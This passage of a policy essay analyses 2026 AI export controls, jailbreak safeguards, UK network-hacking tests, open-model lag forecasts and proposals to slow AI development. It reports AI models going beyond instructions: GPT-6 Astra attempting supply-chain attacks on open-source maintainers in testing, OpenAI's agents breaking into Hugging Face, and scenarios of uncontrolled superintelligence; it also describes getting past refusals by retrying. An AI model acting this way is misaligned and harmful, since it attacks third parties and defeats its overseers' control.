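On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which he reserved the right to change "at any time". Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered these organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so nobody had to check the nationality of individual users. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

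OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day. At the government's request, it limited the release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling this a "short-term step" that would lead to wider release within weeks. No public order required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen what could happen to a company the government considered uncooperative. Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews of its model unsustainable.

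The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The department kept the right to require licences again, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

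Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic said that the answers that still got through might contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. A high success rate is not sufficient by itself, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Anthropic therefore also monitors use of the model to detect and stop people who keep trying. The new classifier also blocked harmless coding and debugging more often.

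Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- Government testers would get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic would quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
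- It would help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this was an extension of work Anthropic and the government had been doing together for nearly two years. The company also still coordinated with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

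The order was the first known American use of export controls to restrict a particular advanced AI model on national security grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously held that remote use of software is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the bureau's website. Congress was also considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

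A person who uses Fable 5 exchanges text with it but never sees its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The government's best reply may be that people can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. Engineers can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. If sharing a program is not a deemed export just because someone could reconstruct its source code, it is hard to see why a conversation with a model should be one just because someone could distill the model.

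Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One lets the government impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about those services, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

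Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Members of Congress had already questioned the order and its effects on American competitiveness and the future development of AI in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). In July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other government agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). If remote use legally counts as an export, the department could require licences for many American AI services that have foreign customers or staff.

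### Access since July

Anthropic has since replaced its short list of partners with a system that lets security teams apply for access. In August it let companies with enterprise plans use Mythos 5 to scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. It also offered $35 million in credits to people securing open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

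The main route is now the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded on 6 October. It lets qualified security professionals use Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks. The programme has three tiers, and teams can apply for the one that suits their work. The original Glasswing partners moved to the Specialized Access tier. Public users still face restrictions on other dangerous subjects. *Behold Mythos!* explains that when a request to Fable 5 involves sensitive biology or chemistry, the model either refuses or passes it to a weaker model, and tells the user.

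On 30 November Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified security teams in the American public sector, through a version of Amazon's cloud that American citizens operate. Approved customers can use it there even with data subject to arms-export rules. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026), a subset of the organisations in its earlier programme reported finding at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

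OpenAI has released models more dangerous than GPT-5.6 without limiting them to a small group of partners. It rates a model's cyber risk as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI later released it as its first Critical model. The public versions of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, have cyber safeguards, so OpenAI's approach resembles Anthropic's release of Fable 5.

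Checking users cannot remove every risk from such models, because a model used by a verified defender with good intentions could still go beyond its instructions. During testing, GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks on open-source software maintainers, according to the title of Gooding's article.

### The UK network tests

The best public evidence of what these models can do without safeguards comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. It builds simulated company networks and asks models to break into them. In April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

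The institute then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The designers of the hardest, Zero Energy, considered how attackers might get in, reviewed its security and did not deliberately leave a way through. A model that succeeds therefore has to find an attack they did not plan.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped its last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)). Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network, because even a model with a 78 per cent success rate would achieve that only about 5 per cent of the time.

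The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, and its median run cost $168. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) emphasises that the conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had turned off the cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real security team might notice an intruder within five hours and shut it out. The result shows that the models can find and follow a new route through a protected network, but not how often they would succeed against active defenders.

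Tests by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware had more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol, but also many failures.

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the British government's NCSC responded to the network results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. These tests concern later OpenAI models, so they cannot show that Fable 5 was dangerous in June. But they do show how much now depends on safeguards, because the public can use versions of the models that broke into Zero Energy.

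### The security case and the objections

The government's case rests on how much harm a failed safeguard could do. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that no company can probably offer perfect protection against jailbreaks at present. If a serious jailbreak gave everyone the abilities of Mythos 5, attackers could do great damage before Anthropic noticed and fixed it, so a government that waited for proof of harm would act too late. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in judging its own safeguards favourably.

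Anthropic's strongest reply is that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new. In the company's own tests, several other models given the same problems, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model tested could write the same demonstration attack, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

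After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a scoring system that helps show where the two sides may have differed. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the last two, since it involved little more than asking the model to fix some code. The technique could alarm someone worried about what such an easy method might unlock next, but not someone looking only at what it had produced so far.

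The comparison with weaker models favours Anthropic, because the report contained no example of Fable 5 doing anything that only a Mythos model could do. The government may have had other evidence, but Lutnick's letter included none. Without a stated standard, other developers could not tell which jailbreaks would lead to a ban. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases, since every company's safeguards have such weaknesses. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

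The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It barred only foreigners, but a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, and a foreign intelligence service could use an account in an American's name. The order closed these routes only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans, so the ban cut off everyone.

Customers lost a product that some had already built into their business, and the programmer Willison called the order "nuts". Allies lost some of their ability to defend themselves, and Axios reports that the sudden withdrawal created uncertainty among them. The loss to defenders may have been considerable, since Glasswing partners found 129,000 vulnerabilities in four months, or about 1,000 a day. However, some of those partners kept Mythos Preview throughout, and a vulnerability remains dangerous until someone fixes it.

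Records of actual attacks so far do not clearly support either side. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers then issued fixes at record rates, but that by September observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers were exploiting familiar vulnerabilities, which less capable models can already find. Restricting the best American models would do little to stop attackers who use open models, though such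 restrictions may be one reason nobody has yet reported a wave of more sophisticated attacks.

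## Forecasts of who will have access and for how long

A restriction works only until other developers match the restricted model, and researchers can estimate from past releases how long that will take. Forecasting who will have access is harder because a few companies and governments decide, and they have made few such decisions so far, including the June order, which lasted only 18 days.

Most forecasts of access are scenarios or arguments, and few come from a model that gives probabilities. One exception is the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that a government will restrict a model's initial release by 2030, but it does not cover who would keep access or for how long. A fuller forecast would need at least one more number, such as the chance that free models would take more than six months to catch up after a restriction. If that chance were 40 per cent,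 there would be a 20 per cent chance that the public goes without the restricted ability for more than six months.

### The British government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of 2030 that officials can test their policies against. "Distribution and model access" is one of six factors that the office considered both influential and highly uncertain. The others are capability, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The office did not estimate how likely each scenario is. It also left out possible British government actions so that departments could try out their own plans.

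The method dates from 2023, when the office consulted more than 70 experts and used five factors, each with two extreme outcomes. This made 32 combinations. The office discarded the implausible ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five most varied and informative. For the 2026 version, the office made job losses a separate factor, rewrote the scenarios and scored each from 1 to 5 on every factor. For access, 1 means that a few companies and countries monopolise the best models and the public has little access to them, while 5 means that many developers compete, open models are about as good as closed ones, and everyone can afford the best ones.

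| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Access score | Who has the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 3 | The United States leads narrowly, and open models have gained on closed ones |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 5 | Many American, European and Chinese developers, with open models close behind closed ones |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | Several American companies; scarce computing power limits use of the best models |
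| Transformation Economy | Continues | 1 | Two American companies, with open models about 18 months behind |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | 2 | A partnership between the American government and leading companies |

Take-Off has the strictest government control, but not the lowest score. At first, only the American government has the best models. The other Five Eyes countries get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. If each delay is three months, a model available to the American government in January would be available to the other Five Eyes countries in April and to the public in July, which fits the office's estimate that the public is about six months behind. Transformation Economy probably scores lower because only two companies lead the market and open models are so far behind, although most people there can afford AI for everyday uses.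 The score combines market concentration, price and openness, so it doesn't show which groups lack access.

Access is widest in a scenario where progress slows and narrowest in scenarios where it continues or accelerates. This pattern largely reflects the office's assumptions that fast progress requires so much data and computing power that only the largest companies can keep up, and that slow progress may let open models catch up.

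The office published the scenarios on 15 June, three days after the American order cut off all users of Fable 5, including those in Britain. Its high-adoption scenarios assume that Britain keeps its access to foreign models. The office considers losing that access only in its outlook to 2040, where it suggests that the United States could stop sharing its leading systems with allies.

### Canada's national-security scenarios

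*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, focuses more on who could control a superintelligence. They wrote the report for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, after a workshop it held with the Canadian government in March 2025. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives.

The scenarios combine five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI, and three possibilities for the number of leading developers (many, few or one). That makes 30 combinations, from which Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five:

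- **AI Stall:** Companies in most countries have caught up with the best models, and anyone with a phone and an internet connection can afford AI.
- **Precarious Precipice:** Most states and even some large companies have their own advanced models, but leading developers and their staff have privileged access to the best.
- **Hypercompetition:** Several superintelligences exist. In one version five private companies control them, and in another the American and Chinese governments do.
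- **Hyperpower:** One company or government controls the only superintelligence and uses it to hold back rivals.
- **Rogue ASI:** A superintelligence exists, but no person controls it.

In the British Take-Off scenario, the public still gets useful models, but later. In Hyperpower, being late is disastrous because Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that whoever controls a superintelligence has complete power over anyone without one. The two reports therefore differ more about how much a lead matters than about who gets the best models.

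Neither set of scenarios is evidence that tight control is likely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them. They consider human control of a superintelligence highly unlikely, but included two scenarios with it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. The scenarios are also not independent of earlier ones. The Canadian report cites *AI 2027* as an example of a scenario study, and the British Take-Off scenario shares several details with *AI 2027*, including delayed access for the Five Eyes and a leaked memo about a disobedient AI.

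The Canadian report's list of causes is more useful for forecasting because people can watch for the causes it names. Factors such as openly released models, theft and weak competition law would each change how many developers are in the lead.

Open releases and theft increase the number of actors with access to dangerous models. Better security and government mergers of AI companies reduce it. Automated research would also reduce it if the first company to achieve it gained decades of progress within months.

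### How long a restriction can last

If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, an ability that a developer withholds will be public about four months later, and withholding the model for longer won't keep the ability from attackers. A government could then maintain a lead of at most four months, and only by restricting each new model in turn.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of repeated calculations on randomly resampled test results. This test is lenient towards open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required them to have the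 higher score.

The difference in scores also supports the longer figure. Open models trailed closed models by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the AI Futures Project's estimated rate of 15 points a year, closed models gain 8 points in about six and a half months.

The lag also varies by skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but in long attacks on simulated networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking.

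The estimated lag also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The table applies each estimate to Claude Mythos Preview, counting from its announcement on 7 April 2026.

| Estimate | Lag | When a free equivalent would appear |
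|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | August 2026 |
| Epoch AI, stricter comparison | 6 months | October 2026 |
| AISI, hacking | 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | 6–7 months | October to November 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months | December 2026 to February 2027 |

### Why August brought no Chinese Mythos

In August, the AI Futures Project doubted that any Chinese model matched Mythos Preview, even though Epoch's index put the lag at four months. The project did not explain why the index might understate the gap, but the way Epoch measures the lag is one possible explanation.

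The lag is the age of the closed model that the best open model can match today, not the time open models will take to match today's best closed model. Suppose the best open and closed models each improve by one point a month, and open models are four months behind. A company then announces a closed model nine points better than the last. The measured lag is still four months, because the best open model matches the best closed model from four months ago. But the best open model is now 13 points behind the new closed one, and open models will need 13 months to catch up to it. The measured lag starts to rise only four months after the jump.

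Epoch's data end seven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, too early to show such a rise. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest advances in hacking it has seen, and warns that the lag it has measured can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

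Epoch AI gives two further reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The index also includes only models with enough public test results, and companies do not always release their best models. The index is therefore a poor guide to how long a withheld model will stay ahead.

### Theft and copying

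These estimates assume that other developers have to build an equivalent model themselves. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model immediately, without the classifiers and monitoring that limit ordinary users. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals Agent-2 a month after it first appears.

Theft would not necessarily make a model public. The thief needs enough chips to run it, and a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat theft mainly as a way for a rival state or company to catch up, and theft is one reason their Hypercompetition scenario has more than one superintelligence.

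Restricting a model can lengthen the lag before competitors match it, because they cannot train their own models on its answers as they can with a public model. Researchers mostly calculate the lag from released models, so a withheld model might stay ahead for longer than those did.

### China's draft export controls

How soon the public catches up also depends on China, whose companies have released many of the best open-weight models. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored about 141, which OpenAI's closed o3-mini had passed in January 2025. Someone who could use gpt-oss-120b but not the Chinese models would therefore have been more than 14 months behind the closed models in April 2026.

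Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to both closed and open-weight models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

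The Chinese government's 16 October draft is milder than the strictest of these options. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that China would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information systems.

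The draft also covers running models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out.

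A foreigner could therefore still use a restricted Chinese model over the internet, whereas the American order in June treated such use as an export. Open models that people have already downloaded would also remain available. Access to future releases is uncertain. If the ministry refused licences for the strongest open models, the public could fall further behind even while Chinese companies kept pace with American ones.

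### A head start for defenders

Supporters of restricted access argue that it gives defenders time. AISI describes the lag as a period in which people with the best closed models can prepare before others have the same abilities without safeguards. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos, which suggests that defenders are using this time.

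Restriction may also slow misuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The developer of a closed model can ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model, but nobody can do this once the weights are public. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again. Open models can also be cheaper to misuse. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the older Claude models it matches.

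Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

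The disagreement is partly about how fast defenders install fixes. Suppose a hospital updates its software every six months and free models catch up after four. If a fix is ready on the first day, the hospital has a two in three chance of installing it before then. If finding and writing the fix takes two months, the chance falls to one in three.

Fixes can also help attackers, because they reveal where the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A head start is therefore most useful for software that updates quickly. It is less useful against biological weapons, because better detection of new diseases and controls on DNA synthesis would probably take longer than four months to put in place.

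### Concentrated power and dependent allies

Critics of restriction worry about the people who keep access. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that a small group inside a company or government could use a superintelligence to disempower everyone else permanently. They doubt that checks and balances would prevent this, even in an established democracy, especially if the group controlled the army. One remedy they suggest is an international organisation whose members include rival military powers, so that each could retaliate if another tried to seize control.

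But they also want governments to limit the spread of models that could help people carry out catastrophic attacks. These positions are compatible, because several independent bodies can share control of a model that is unavailable to the public. With the June order, however, a single government department decided who could have the models.

The danger of this concentration depends on how quickly rivals catch up. A government four months ahead in finding software flaws has a temporary advantage. If the same lead let it sabotage its rivals' AI projects, the advantage could become permanent. People who expect such a decisive lead have the strongest reason to fear restriction, but also to fear theft and open release.

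Allies have a more immediate concern, because the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access to Mythos Preview in June. In the British Take-Off scenario, middle powers such as Britain lose much of their influence. Open models offer some protection, because a provider cannot change or withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. But countries that use open models can become dependent on the provider for newer ones. In the Government Office for Science's Open Frontier scenario, which has the widest access of the five scenarios, Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe, and China uses that position to gain influence.

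### Evidence that outsiders cannot examine

Restricted access also makes it harder for independent researchers to check what developers say about their models. Some safety research, such as studying how a model arrives at its answers, requires the model's weights. Researchers without access have to work on open models that are months behind the best closed ones.

Developers can reply that they let selected outsiders, such as AISI and METR, examine closed models. This access gives a few experts better evidence than any open model could, but the developer chooses the experts and may redact what they publish.

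How much this secrecy limits outsiders depends on whether older open models behave like the newest closed ones. If they do, outsiders can find most problems a few months late. If some abilities appear suddenly, as advanced hacking did with Mythos Preview, outsiders will not find them by studying open models until an open model has them.

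## What a training delay or an international agreement would change

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates do not account for deliberate slowdowns. Companies and governments could respond to fast progress by slowing development, so a forecaster can be right about what is technically feasible but wrong about when it will happen.

Governments are more likely to halt AI development if progress is fast, so adjusting a forecast by the average chance of a halt understates the effect. Suppose half of all possible futures are fast enough to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if governments don't intervene. Governments halt development before that milestone in 40 per cent of the fast futures, and also halt it in 10 per cent of the slow ones. The overall chance of a halt is 25 per cent, and applying that average would give a 37.5 per cent chance of reaching the milestone. The correct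 figure is 30 per cent, because most of the halts happen in futures that would otherwise have reached it.

The length of a slowdown matters as much as its probability, and the delays proposed in 2026 ranged from two weeks to ten years.

### Why Amodei came to favour slower progress

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also alarmed him. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers,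 and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in calls for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to prevent later dangers seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time for safety research.

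He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. OpenAI has accepted part of the argument. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes its view that the world may at some point need to pace the development of frontier models.

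### A legal speed limit and Anthropic's own measures

Amodei turned this plan into an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). Besides risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, he wants a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement. He wants to prevent models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding, but he would still let AI companies use models to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, as they have for years. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could make the period much longer. He would also let the government block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety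 and security.

Anthropic has voluntarily taken some smaller steps, which Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*:

- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.
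- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using the model for capabilities research.
- It paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

Anthropic's researchers can still use unreleased models, so the pause on releases mainly widens the gap between the models the public has and those the company has. The 14-day wait slows the feedback loop only slightly.

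Some readers doubted that the training delay was a real sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, by StanislavKrym (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone at the company would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders cannot tell whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans, but evaluators with employee-like access could.

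### How six weeks become two or three days

A day later, the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In its modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The effect is so small because Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research. During the six-week delay, its staff and AI agents keep finding better algorithms, which the run starting in January can use. The new model arrives six weeks late but is better than one trained from November would have been. Anthropic's main loss is that its researchers have to work with older models for six more weeks.

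A calculation much cruder than the project's simulations shows how large that loss might be. If the new model makes research 5 per cent faster, researchers who go six weeks without it lose 5 per cent of 42 days, or 2.1 days of work at the old pace. They then need two days at the new pace to make that up.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Time lost through a six-week delay |
|---|---|
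| 5% | 2 days |
| 8% | 3 days |
| 50% | 14 days |
| 100% | 21 days |

The project's estimate therefore corresponds to a new model that makes research about 5 to 8 per cent faster. A larger improvement is quite possible, since the project's figures for AI's effect on overall progress rose from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November. However, several models contributed to that rise, and Anthropic can improve its existing models with further training during the delay.

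The estimate depends even more on two other assumptions. Dangerous capabilities would arrive about six weeks later if Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, and nearly six weeks later if the postponed model were itself the first dangerous one. A delay of two to three days makes sense only if the danger comes from a later model, giving the company time to catch up.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, launching its next model six weeks late uses up almost half of that lead, even if AI research as a whole barely slows. Postponing dangerous capabilities was also not the main purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been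 worthwhile regardless of when those capabilities arrive.

### Waiting before every model

A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Lifland gives these median delays, all of them very uncertain:

| Wait before using a new model for research | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

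Each wait delays progress by less than its full length, for the same reason as the training delay, but the company has to wait again with every model. The later milestone is delayed more because more models come before it, and because more progress happens in two weeks once research has accelerated. A compulsory wait also sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement, which in Ord's analysis rules out the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion.

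The figures for 60 to 90 days are generous because they assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by upgrading its research model in small steps.

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example in which a company cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing power, leaving more for customers and other uses. The company would log the type of work, the model and the hours of chip time for every job on its chips, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think that companies could cheat a basic version of this system, but that further checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

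If computing power has a weight of 0.45 in research, as in Kwa's worked example, this cut would slow research to about 58 per cent of its previous speed. Research would slow further if the company's AI agents had to run on the same 20 per cent. Inspectors would not have to judge how dangerous a model is, but they would have to decide what counts as capabilities research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could improve both its safety and its usefulness.

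### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project recommends an agreement between the United States and China to gain years of extra time instead of months. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes this "Plan A" year by year. The six authors, who include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt, do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they predict what would happen if governments did.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
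|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the agreement |
| 2030 | Superintelligence would have arrived without it |
| Early 2030s | Both countries gradually allow more capable AI |
| Mid-2030s | They pause at Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives |

Under the agreement, companies can still train and sell models, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. Most of the improvement comes from using more chips. Companies must publish the algorithms they discover, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo saying that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

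Plan A would also change who has access to the best models. In *AI 2027*, only a few officials and employees know what the best model can do, whereas in Plan A dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders and the public can use the results. During the pause, AI researchers work on alignment in guarded data centres, and the pause can continue past 2040 if they fail.

Even in this scenario, the economy grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33 and only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours Podcast.

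### Checking compliance

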